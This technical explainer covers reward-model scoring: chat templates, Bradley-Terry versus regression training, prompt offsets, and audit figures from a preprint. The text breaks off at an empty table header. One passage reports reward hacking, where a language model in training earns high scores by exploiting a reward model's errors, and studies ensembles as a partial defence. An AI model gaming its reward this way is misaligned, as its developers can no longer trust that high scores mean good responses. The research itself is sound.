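# Comparing reward model scores across prompts: offsets, prompt sensitivity and neutral prompts

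## What a reward model reads and what its score means

A reward model is a neural network, usually an adapted language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers of chat assistants train reward models on human judgements, then use the scores where asking people again would be too slow or expensive. The response, or completion, is the text being scored. The prompt is everything before it: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant), the earlier turns of the conversation, and the last user message.

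The makers of reward models sometimes warn against comparing scores across prompts. If a response to a question about income tax scores 2.1 and a response to a request for a poem scores 1.4, the scores don't show that the tax answer is better. According to the model card for NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, a higher score means higher quality among responses to the same prompt, but not between responses to different prompts. NVIDIA's card for a September 2025 model, which also takes as input a principle that the user wants the response to fulfil, is less explicit, but it too defines the meaning of a higher score only "for the same prompt". Neither card gives a reason. The reason is partly how the model computes a score, but mostly how people train it.

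### From a conversation to one number

Skywork, a developer of open reward models, publishes a short script that shows the whole scoring procedure. The prompt is a word problem in which Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to Mark, buys 1 more and splits the rest equally among herself and her 2 siblings. One response gives an answer of 3 apples each. The other leaves Jane out of the count, divides 9 by 2 to get 4.5, and gives 4 as the answer.

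The script starts from a list of turns, each with a role (user, assistant or, if there is a system prompt, system) and a text. A chat template joins the turns into a single string, with markers that show where each turn begins and its role. The response to be scored is the final assistant turn. Templates differ between models, and a wrong or damaged one can change the score, so a careful user takes the reward model's own template.

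A tokeniser then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer. A word's integer can depend on what surrounds it. In Hugging Face's documentation for *GPT-2*, an early language model, "Hello" becomes 15496 at the start of a text and 18435 after a space. Chat templates normally put a marker between prompt and response, which keeps this effect small. The input length is also limited (to 4,096 tokens for the NVIDIA models), so a long prompt leaves less room for the response.

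The tokens then go through the transformer, a stack of layers that does most of the model's computation. Each token starts as a vector, and in every layer an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with information from other positions. In GPT-2 and the many later models that share its design, a token can use information only from tokens before it. The prompt comes before the response, so the vectors at the prompt's positions are the same for every response. The vectors at the response's positions can use information from the prompt in every layer, so the word "four" in a response can have different representations after a sum about apples and after a question about string quartets.

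From the last layer the model keeps a single vector, h(x, y), the state at the last real token of the input. (Shorter inputs in a batch carry filler tokens at the end, which do not count.) That position has the whole prompt x and the whole response y behind it. A small linear layer multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and adds up the products:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Some versions of this linear head add a constant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the linear head as the default design. The idea goes back at least to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang and colleagues took a language model and replaced the layer that turns states into next-token predictions with a projection to a single number.

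This calculation does not separate the prompt's contribution from the response's. The vector h depends on both, and no intermediate quantity gives a score for the response alone.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a preprint on selecting responses across prompts, scored the final response in multi-turn conversations with the full history and again with only the last user turn. Removing the earlier turns moved the score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models tested. These figures come from that preprint alone, and such a shift does not necessarily indicate a fault. A reply such as "Yes, the second one" can be judged only in context, so a good reward model should score it differently when the history is removed.

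On the apples question, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model gives the correct response 13.69 and the wrong one −9.19, while its 27-billion-parameter model gives them 0.56 and −8.5. Both models score the correct response higher by a wide margin, but they give it very different scores, so neither the size nor the sign of a score has a fixed meaning across reward models. Whether a score means the same thing across prompts within a single model depends on how that model was trained.

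### What comparisons teach the model

Reward models are usually trained on preferences between responses to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such dataset was collected. Annotators rated two responses to a prompt separately on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could report that neither response was valid, but they could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three verdicts closest to each other, discarded the tenth of tasks where even those three differed widely, and dropped the 22 percent where the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

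Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank between four and nine completions of each prompt. This is cheaper per comparison, since a ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Labellers in both projects compared only answers to the same prompt. This restriction is mostly a convention. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory doesn't require it, and makes a case for comparing answers across prompts.

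To turn preferences into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂, under prompt x, as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to 1. Bradley–Terry training fits the network's weights so that these probabilities match the recorded choices, which comes down to minimising, on average over all pairs,

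loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the responses that scored 2.1 and 1.4 had answered the same prompt. The difference is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring response two times in three. The loss is 0.40 if the annotator chose that response and 1.10 if the annotator chose the other one. In the second case, the training update is larger and narrows the gap between the scores.

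Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7.1 and 6.4, but the difference is still 0.7, so the probability and the loss don't change. Training therefore cannot directly correct a prompt offset, an amount c(x) added equally to the scores of all responses to prompt x. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the resulting model as an absolute measuring device.

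The probability in the formula is defined only for a pair of responses to the same prompt. Lambert at one point describes a reward model as giving the probability that a text is of high quality, though he adds in brackets that this means the chosen answer in a pair. For a single score of 2.1, σ(2.1) is 0.89, but that is the predicted chance of beating a response to the same prompt that scores exactly zero, and nothing in the training makes zero a typical score or a bad one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that anyone who needs a probability from a single score, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe to show, has to fit an additional calibration step.

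### Training on ratings, and asking a language model for a grade

A regression reward model uses the same network but learns from ratings instead of comparisons. An annotator grades each response, and training minimises the squared difference between the model's output and that grade. Wang and colleagues trained one version with five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and another for helpfulness alone, on a scale from 0 to 4.

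Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, a regression loss can correct an offset shared by all of a prompt's scores. Suppose the annotators rated the two responses 3 and 2, and the model returns 2.1 and 1.4. The squared errors are 0.81 and 0.36. Adding 5 to both outputs raises the squared errors to 16.81 and 19.36 but leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski write in their derivation that regression pulls the level of each prompt's scores toward the level of its ratings.

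Training on ratings makes scores comparable across prompts only if the ratings themselves are comparable. If annotators grade a tax answer against other tax answers and a poem against other poems, a 3 for one and a 3 for the other need not mean equal quality, and the model will learn the annotators' habit. Ratings are also coarse. Wang and colleagues found that when annotators had to choose between two responses with identical helpfulness ratings, they still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases. Ratings therefore miss some differences that comparisons capture, although comparisons don't record how good either response is. Regression models can still rank responses very well; *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that they beat Bradley–Terry models by a large margin on matched data.

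Some models combine the two. NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward was first trained as a regression model for helpfulness, then with Bradley–Terry training on preferences. Its model card warns against comparing scores between prompts. NVIDIA doesn't explain why, but the later stage may have left the scores free to drift from the levels learned from the ratings.

A language-model judge needs no special head. The user gives it an instruction such as "rate the helpfulness of this response from 1 to 5", along with the prompt and the response, and the model replies with a number. (Many judges instead receive two responses and name the better one, which gives a comparison but no score.) Single-digit scores often tie, and there are two common ways to get finer ones. If the model's internal probabilities are available, one can average the digits weighted by their probabilities. A judge that puts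 probability 0.70 on "5", 0.25 on "4" and 0.05 on "3" gives a grade of 4.65. Otherwise, one can sample several digits and take their mean. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the first method for three open judges and the second for two commercial Claude models, with ten digits per response. With the second method, 27 percent of the pairs within a prompt were still tied for one Claude model and 36 percent for the other.

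The grades also bunch at the top. For the three open judges in that preprint, the most probable digit was 5 on 55 to 77 percent of the responses, and the median grade was between 4.62 and 4.89. A judge's grade, like a reward model's score, is a number that a model produced after reading a particular prompt, so a 4 for a poem may not equal a 4 for a tax answer. This needs checking, even though the words attached to the scale make a judge's 4 look more absolute than a reward model's 1.4.

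| Kind of scorer | What it learns from, or receives | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | choices between responses to one prompt | a position relative to other responses to that prompt |
| Regression reward model | a separate rating for each response | a prediction of the annotators' rating |
| Language-model judge | an instruction with a grading scale | the grade, or an average of possible grades |

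### What people do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is to rank several responses to the same prompt, which is also what the standard benchmarks test. Best-of-n sampling uses this ranking to choose an answer. An assistant writes n candidate answers to a user's question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets only the highest-scoring one.

In reinforcement learning, the scores are used to train another model. That model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of the model being trained so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Wang and colleagues used their reward model this way with REINFORCE, one of the older reinforcement learning algorithms.

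Developers also use scores to filter training data. In pooled selection, a developer keeps the highest-scoring examples from a large collection of prompts and responses, regardless of which prompt they belong to. Skywork did something close to this when it assembled the training data for its own reward models. It picked the top samples in mathematics, code and other categories by their scores from an existing model, ArmoRM, but first subtracted 0.1 from the average scores in one subset of the data and 0.05 in another, to favour samples from the remaining subsets. The developers evidently did not want to compare raw scores directly across sources.

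People also compare systems by their scores. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose among differently trained versions of a language model, and found that the scores predicted human preferences better than loss on held-out text, the usual measure. For the same reason, people may want to compare two assistants by their average score in live conversations, or one assistant before and after a change to its system prompt.

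Comparing scores from different prompts raises two separate issues. The first is the offset, the part of a score that depends only on the prompt. If a tax response scores 2.1 and a poem scores 1.4, but the model adds 1 to every answer about tax, the tax response would score only 1.1 without that offset, below the poem. The second is prompt sensitivity, which is whether the model's preference between two responses changes with the prompt as it should. A one-line answer should score higher than a full page when the user asked for one line, and lower when the user asked for a thorough explanation. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. It may add a large offset for every prompt and still rank each pair of responses correctly. Or it may ignore the prompt entirely, adding no offset, and score an eloquent answer to the wrong question above a plain answer to the right one.

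## Which comparisons the prompt can spoil

An offset is easier to reason about than prompt sensitivity, because a few lines of algebra show which comparisons it can affect. It almost never affects comparisons within a single prompt. It can affect any ranking, threshold or average that combines scores from different prompts, as most comparisons between separate conversations do.

### Why Bradley–Terry training leaves the offset free

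Take any score function r(x, y) and any function c(x) of the prompt alone, and define

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this difference between the scores. So r and r′ have the same loss on every dataset in which the two responses in each pair share a prompt. The proof puts no limit on c(x), which could be enormous for one prompt and zero for a paraphrase of it.

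Complete preference data would determine the scores for each prompt up to a single unknown offset. Because σ is strictly increasing, if r and r′ predict the same probability for every pair of responses to x, they must also give every pair the same score difference. So r′(x, y) − r(x, y) is the same for every response y to x, and this constant is the offset.

This result appears in several papers under different names. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call c(x) the prompt bias and attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model being underdetermined. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), put two score functions in the same equivalence class if their difference depends only on the prompt. All functions in a class predict the same preferences. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that c may also depend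 on something that all the responses to a prompt share.

Chess ratings use nearly the same formula and have the same gap. If the members of two clubs never play each other, adding 200 points to everyone in one club doesn't change the predicted result of any game that is played, so the ratings can't show which club is stronger. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models in similar terms. The Bradley–Terry model is for items that people can compare directly, so strictly speaking each prompt has its own Bradley–Terry model with its own parameters. A reward model replaces all of these with one network, which returns scores for every prompt as if they shared a scale, although no comparison in the training data links one prompt to another.

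The proof covers the plain loss, but developers sometimes add terms to it. Hong and colleagues, for example, add a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch toward zero. Adding 5 to every score would raise that penalty, but adding 5 to both scores for one prompt and subtracting 5 from both scores for another in the same batch would not.

A squared-error loss on ratings does react to an offset, as the earlier example with ratings of 3 and 2 showed. Let r̄ be the mean score of a prompt's responses and h̄ their mean rating. The average squared error for that prompt splits into two parts:

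average squared error = variance of the errors + (r̄ − h̄)²

An offset c(x) doesn't change the variance of the errors, because it moves every error by the same amount. It changes the other part, the squared mean error, to (r̄ + c(x) − h̄)². This is smallest when c(x) = h̄ − r̄, which makes the prompt's mean score equal its mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to design a training experiment in which only the squared mean error varied. Training directly pulls the mean score toward the mean rating only for prompts in the training data. For a new prompt, the mean score depends on what the network has generalised from those prompts.

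### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores three responses to prompt A at 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, and three responses to prompt B at 0.8, 0.1 and −0.9. A developer who keeps the top two of the six gets the best response to each prompt.

Adding 2 to every B score gives 2.8, 2.1 and 1.1. The top two responses are now both from B, and even the worst B response outscores the best A response.

The differences within B are still 0.7, 1.0 and 1.7. If the annotators preferred the higher-scoring response in all six pairs (three for each prompt), the average Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 both before and after the shift. Collecting more comparisons within A or within B would never favour one version over the other.

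Annotators' ratings can distinguish the original B scores from the shifted ones. The original scores have a mean of 0. Suppose the ratings of the same responses, on the same scale, have a mean of 0.5. The squared difference between the means is then 0.25 for the original scores and 2.25 for the shifted ones. An offset of 0.5 would make it zero.

### Comparisons that an offset cannot affect

The table extends a list by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski to reinforcement learning and to ensembles, which are sets of reward models that score the same responses.

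| Use of the scores | Effect of a different offset for each prompt |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two responses to one prompt | none |
| Best-of-n sampling for one prompt | none |
| Comparing two systems on identical prompts | cancels |
| Optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning | none |
| Pooled selection | changes which responses stay |
| One threshold for all prompts | changes which responses pass |
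| Averages over different mixes of prompts | adds a gap unrelated to the responses |
| Spread or minimum over an ensemble | changes the result, even within one prompt |

A choice between two responses to the same prompt depends on which one scores higher, and an offset doesn't change that. Best-of-n sampling is a series of such choices. An offset doesn't change the size of the difference either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.7 means a predicted two-in-three chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, whatever the prompt, so a developer can use score gaps to find the pairs with the clearest winners in a large collection. This assumes that the model's probabilities are equally accurate for all prompts, which can be false even though the offset cancels.

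Suppose two systems answer the same list of prompts and one reward model scores all the answers. The difference between their average scores is the average, over prompts, of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and the prompt's offset c(x) cancels in each term. This works only if both averages cover exactly the same prompts. If one system fails to answer the fifty hardest prompts and the developer leaves them out of that system's average, the offsets no longer cancel.

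Reinforcement learning also compares scores within a prompt, though this is harder to see. Developers usually train the language model to get high scores while staying close to the model it started from. For a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) over responses y from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, the KL divergence measures how far apart their response probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) to the scores adds exactly c(x) to the average, whichever responses π favours, because the probabilities sum to one. So the best π stays the same. The formula for that best model leads to the same conclusion:

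π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. An offset c(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, makes use of this freedom. Solving the formula for the score gives

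r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt offset. It can't be calculated in practice, because that would require summing over every possible response. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one response's reward from another's. DPO can therefore train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Developers sometimes use the remaining term, β · log(π/π_ref), as a score. That score is no more comparable across prompts than a reward model's, because its level on each prompt follows from the rule that probabilities sum to one, not from any judgement of quality.

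The result for reinforcement learning concerns the optimum. Training moves toward it in noisy steps, and large differences in score level between prompts can make the steps noisier. Many algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting an estimate of the prompt's expected score from each score.

A more serious limit is that the proof requires the offset to be the same for every response to a prompt, and a network that reads prompt and response as one text may not learn such an offset. This is the main argument of Wang and colleagues in the prompt-template paper. If nearly all the training responses to requests for an academic paper are in academic format, the network can attach a high level to the format instead of the request. Then, if someone asks for a short brief and the language model writes an academic paper on the right subject, that response gets the high level too and may outscore a proper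 brief.

In one of their examples, the user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A reward model with ordinary Bradley–Terry training scores a technology article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15). This fits the explanation, but the model could also have misjudged the format. Either way, a bonus that depends on the response's format is not a function c(x) of the prompt alone, so it can spoil best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning as well as comparisons across prompts.

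### Comparisons that an offset can change

The prompt can distort pooled selection because pooling ranks responses to different prompts together, as in the example with prompts A and B. Keeping the best response to each prompt would avoid this problem, but it would also keep the best of four bad answers to one question and discard the second-best of four excellent answers to another, which is why developers want to pool responses.

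A single threshold has the same weakness. An operator might show users only answers that score above 0.5, or send a question to a more capable model when its draft answer scores lower. In the example, one response to each prompt scores above 0.5 before the shift. After the shift, one response to A and all three responses to B do. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because no single value can correct for two different offsets.

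Offsets change an assistant's average score by an amount that depends on its mix of prompts. Suppose the offset is 0 for questions about tax and 2 for requests for poems, and two assistants are equally good at both. If 80 percent of the first assistant's prompts and 50 percent of the second's are requests for poems, the offset adds 1.6 points to the first average and 1.0 to the second. The averages then differ by 0.6 only because people asked the two assistants for different things.

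Offsets can cause problems even within a single prompt when reward models are combined in an ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) studied ensembles as a defence against reward hacking, in which a language model in training earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. If several reward models have different errors, a response that exploits one model's errors may not score highly with the rest. The paper found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, partly because the members share some errors.

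Each member of an ensemble can have its own offset for each prompt without affecting its training loss. According to Wang and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues argued that this makes statistics over the members' scores meaningless. For a plain average, the objection applies only to comparisons across prompts. Averaging the members' scores also averages their offsets, which shifts every response to a prompt by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. But the offsets can distort the minimum and the spread, which a cautious developer would want to use, even among responses to the same prompt.

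Suppose two reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Model Q | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gap between models | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Model Q with 2 added | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| New minimum | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New gap | 1.4 | 2.1 |

A developer who ranks by the minimum would choose response 2 before the shift and response 1 after it. One who treats the gap between the models' scores as a sign of uncertainty would also reverse which response they consider more uncertain. Yet the shift changes neither model Q's preference between the two responses nor its loss. The developer has to put the models' scores on a common level for each prompt before computing a minimum or a spread.

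### Separate conversations

When two assistants are compared by their average scores on live conversations, the scores are for replies to different questions, of different lengths, after different histories. These differences make offsets likely, so offsets can distort the comparison even if both assistants serve the same kind of user.

Starting every conversation with the same question keeps the prompt the same only for the first reply. The prompt for the second reply includes the assistant's first reply, and a terse assistant may also get more follow-up questions than a thorough one. Changing an assistant's system prompt changes the prompt for every reply, so scores from before and after the change are for different prompts even when users ask the same things.

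Randomly assigning users to assistants gives both assistants about the same mix of opening questions, provided there are enough users. The offsets then add noise to the comparison of first replies but don't favour either assistant. This is less true in later turns, because the assistants' earlier replies have influenced the prompts.

A stricter method is to save a set of real conversations, each up to some user message, and have both assistants write the next reply to each. The prompts are then identical and the offsets cancel, provided the reward model also gets the same system prompt for both. Because neither assistant continues from its own earlier replies, this method can't measure how well either one handles a whole conversation.

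The same caution applies within one conversation. If the score falls from 2.0 at the second reply to 1.2 at the tenth, the replies may have gotten worse, or the reward model may give lower scores after long histories.

### How large the effects are in released models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured several of these effects in downloadable models. Their results come from one preprint, and most have not been independently checked yet. The main analysis uses six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three were trained on pairs (two from Skywork and one from the Tulu 3 project), and three were trained on ratings (ArmoRM, URM and DPA). The rating-trained models have several outputs, and the preprint uses the one for helpfulness. Some tests also cover smaller and larger reward models, up to 72 billion parameters, and three open language-model judges. To check their scoring, they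 compared twelve benchmark results with published values, and all were within one percentage point.

The study draws on four main datasets:

| Data | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 378 | 4 | helpfulness from 0 to 4, one annotator per response |
| HelpSteer2 | 519 | 2 | helpfulness from 0 to 4, mean of three annotators |
| RoSE | 500 news articles | 8 summaries | share of key facts that the summary includes |
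| IFEval | 541 | 6 | whether the response passes automatic checks of its instructions |

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 here mean the validation parts of those datasets, which developers normally hold back from training. All the HelpSteer prompts are single questions, while 163 of the HelpSteer2 prompts are longer conversations. In most selection tests, the researchers kept the top-scoring 30 percent of responses. They computed 95 percent uncertainty intervals by recalculating each result on many random resamples of the prompts.

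The threshold test shows that a score threshold chosen to accept a certain share of responses on one dataset can accept a much larger share on another. The researchers split the HelpSteer prompts into two halves and, for each of the six reward models, found the threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of the responses in the other half, but 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.

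The exception was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which kept 32 to 33 percent. Its preference data include 94 of the 511 distinct opening messages in the HelpSteer2 validation set, but this overlap is a weak explanation because URM's developers also used HelpSteer2 data, and URM's threshold kept 58 to 60 percent.

Offsets could explain the jump in acceptance, but so could better responses in HelpSteer2, because even a perfect scorer would accept more of them. The accepted responses had similar mean ratings on both datasets (3.17 to 3.38 on the folds used to set the thresholds, 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2), which gives some support to the second explanation. But different annotators rated the two datasets under different rules, so the same rating may not mean the same quality on both.

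The researchers also fitted thresholds to limit how many poor responses were accepted. On the original folds, at most 3.1 percent of accepted responses had ratings below 2. On HelpSteer2, 3.4 to 8.5 percent did, and for four of the six models the share stayed within five percentage points of its original value. The increase is small in absolute terms, but for some models the share was several times higher than on the original folds.

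The evidence on prompt length is easier to interpret because it comes from a single dataset, with human ratings of the same responses for comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the 356 single-question HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length. All seventeen models tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, and the interval excluded zero for fifteen of them. Human helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.08. The language-model judges also graded responses to the longer prompts lower, by 0.25 to 0.28 standard deviations.

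People may also have rated responses to longer prompts slightly lower, since the interval includes a small drop. For ten of the seventeen models, though, scores dropped further than human ratings did, by more than the uncertainty. The responses themselves could explain part of this, since replies to long and short prompts differ, and many of the gaps remained when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same short instruction. Whatever the cause, a developer who pools scores from these models would keep fewer responses to long prompts than the human ratings justify.

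When the researchers included multi-turn conversations, the drop grew to between 0.21 and 0.73 standard deviations, again with no clear difference in human ratings. Most of the longer half were then multi-turn conversations, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of conversation history.

Splitting the prompts into two balanced halves by topic moved the average score by only 0.15 standard deviations at most. But such broad halves can hide large offsets for particular topics if high scores on one topic cancel low scores on another in the same half.

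In the 163 multi-turn conversations, keeping only the last user turn shifted scores by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, as noted earlier. Removing only the assistant's earlier turns usually shifted them less, by 0.28 to 0.60 standard deviations for sixteen of the seventeen models. DPA's scores shifted by 1.40 standard deviations, twice as much as when the whole history was removed.

These figures are the average size of score changes in either direction. Part of a change may be an offset shared by all responses to that conversation, and the rest depends on how well the particular response fits the conversation before it. The figures are therefore a rough upper limit on the size of the problem.

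The last test comes closest to comparing assistants on separate conversations. Five small language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families each answered the 356 single-question prompts, and twelve reward models ranked them by average score. The researchers then repeated the ranking twenty times with prompts that differed between language models. Each time, they randomly assigned each language model one of four subsets (long prompts, short prompts, or either half of the topics), redrawing if all five got the same one.

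The ranking never changed with four of the twelve reward models. It changed in one of the twenty assignments with another model, and in 7 to 12 of them with the other seven. Someone using one of those seven could easily have ranked the assistants differently just because the assistants had answered different questions.

Offsets may not have caused all of these changes. Each subset has only some of the prompts, so the averages are noisier, and two assistants of similar quality can swap places by chance. The researchers corrected for offsets by subtracting a baseline for each prompt, then compared the rankings with those of a 70-billion-parameter judge that had seen every answer. The correction raised agreement by at most 0.10 on Kendall's tau (a measure of how well two rankings match, from −1 to 1), and every interval included zero. With only five assistants, the test could easily miss a real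 improvement.

### Unconstrained offsets can still be informative

Bradley–Terry training can't correct an offset, but the offset isn't necessarily random. The same network scores responses to every prompt, so what it learns from comparisons on some prompts also affects the level of its scores on others. Suppose it learns from thousands of pairs to lower a response's score by about 2 points for a factual error. If four different responses to a hard question all contain an error, the network may lower all four scores by 2 points. Comparisons among those four wouldn't have required this, but their low average is correct because they are worse than four accurate answers to an easier question.

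Effects with no such justification can change scores across many prompts in the same way. If a reward model gives lower scores after long prompts, the average falls for all long prompts, including those with excellent answers. A prompt's average score can reflect both justified and unjustified effects, and we can't separate them using the scores alone.

The evidence so far suggests that the useful part of the offset can be substantial. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average from its scores on HelpSteer, pooled selection got worse for all six main models. How useful the offset is depends on how much quality differs between prompts in the data. Human ratings vary noticeably from prompt to prompt on HelpSteer but hardly at all on HelpSteer2, so an offset has much less to reflect on HelpSteer2.

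In the example with prompts A and B, adding 2 to the B scores could be a mistake, or it could be a correction that raises three good answers above three poor ones. The original and shifted scores fit the preference data equally well. To choose between them, a developer needs outside evidence about quality that is comparable across prompts, such as ratings from people who judged answers to both A and B by the same standard.

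## Measuring how much the prompt moves a score

The algebra of offsets shows which comparisons are at risk, but how strongly a given reward model's scores depend on the prompt has to be measured. The basic test is to score the same response again with a different prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran several versions of this test on their six main models. Their main measure is the wrong-prompt penalty, the average drop in a response's score when another prompt replaces its own. They divide the drop by the standard deviation of the model's original scores so that models with different scales can be compared. All figures from this audit come from their preprint alone.

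### Settings to check first

A mistake in how the text reaches the model can change the result a great deal. The most damaging one in the preprint is a missing end-of-sequence marker, the token with which most chat templates close the response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the marker and repeated the test with random prompts:

| Model | Penalty without the end marker | Change from normal |
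|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 0.51 | −2.65 |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 2.22 | −1.37 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.52 | −0.57 |
| ArmoRM | 0.68 | −2.96 |
| URM | 0.28 | −2.97 |

Without the end marker, the penalty fell by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five models. Tulu 3's penalty fell less because it is normally only 1.09. The sixth model, DPA, uses a template without an end marker. A developer who tested URM without the marker would conclude that the prompt hardly affects its scores, even though its normal penalty is 3.25.

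The likely reason is that the linear head reads the vector at the last token. If that token was always the end marker in training, the head never learned to use the vector at a final full stop. Removing the marker at the start of the text had much less effect, changing the penalty by at most 0.12.

Truncation can silently remove the end marker. When an input exceeds the length limit, cutting it on the right removes the end of the response and the marker, while cutting on the left removes the system prompt and the first turns. Swapping prompts can cause truncation, because a response that fitted with its own prompt may not fit with a longer one. The longest input in the HelpSteer2 tests was 3,746 tokens, below the limit of 4,096. Tokenisers differ, though, and on the IFEval data four of DPA's inputs were too long, while the other five models had none. A careful audit counts the truncated inputs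 under every prompt and drops those responses from the whole comparison.

Batching is another possible source of error. If the software reads the vector at one of the filler tokens that pad shorter inputs, or lets attention include the filler, a response's score will depend on which other inputs are in its batch. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report no test of this, but anyone can check by scoring a hundred responses one at a time and again in batches. They did rerun three models on a second type of GPU with 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.9996 or higher. A constant shift wouldn't lower the correlation, so the raw differences are worth checking too.

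It also helps to reproduce a published result. RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2, test whether a reward model ranks responses to the same prompt the way people did. The twelve comparisons mentioned earlier came within one percentage point of the published results, but ArmoRM, whose published results combine its several outputs, was harder to reproduce. Using that combination, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came within 1.2 points of the published figure on RewardBench but fell 4.8 points short on RewardBench 2, and they don't explain the shortfall. The choice of output also affects the audit, since ArmoRM's wrong-prompt penalty is about 3.6 for its helpfulness output and 2.3 for the combination.

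Matching a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient, because an error that shifts all of a prompt's scores equally doesn't change the rankings within that prompt.

### One response under many prompts

It helps to write a score as a sum of three parts:

r(x, y) = c(x) + q(y) + m(x, y)

Here c(x) is the prompt offset, q(y) is a part that stays with the response whatever the prompt, and m(x, y) is the match effect, which depends on how this response fits this prompt. Replacing prompt x with prompt x′ changes the score by

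r(x, y) − r(x′, y) = [c(x) − c(x′)] + [m(x, y) − m(x′, y)]

Subtracting a response's scores under the original and replacement prompts removes the part that depends only on the response. For a single response, the difference still mixes the two prompts' offsets with the loss of fit between prompt and response. If the replacements are random prompts from the same dataset, each prompt is as likely to replace another as to be replaced, so the offset differences average out to about zero over many responses. The average penalty then measures the match effect and gives almost no information about the size of the offsets.

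Different replacements answer different questions:

| Replacement | What it mainly tests | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Three paraphrases | sensitivity to wording | small changes of meaning in the paraphrase |
| Four random prompts | whether the response has to fit the prompt | effects of prompt length and topic |
| Four random prompts within 10 percent of the original length | the same, with length held nearly constant | effects of topic |
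| The four most similar prompts in the dataset | whether a related topic is enough | that even the most similar prompt is far away |
| Three related prompts that ask for something else | whether the task matters beyond the topic | different offsets for the newly written prompts |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied all of these to the HelpSteer2 validation responses. They used Qwen3-8B, a general language model, to write the paraphrases and the related tasks. In the table, "similar topic" means the prompts closest by sentence embedding, a numerical summary of a text's meaning. The paraphrase shift is the average size of the score change in either direction, and the other columns give the average fall in score.

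| Model | Random prompt | Same length | Similar topic | Related task | Paraphrase shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
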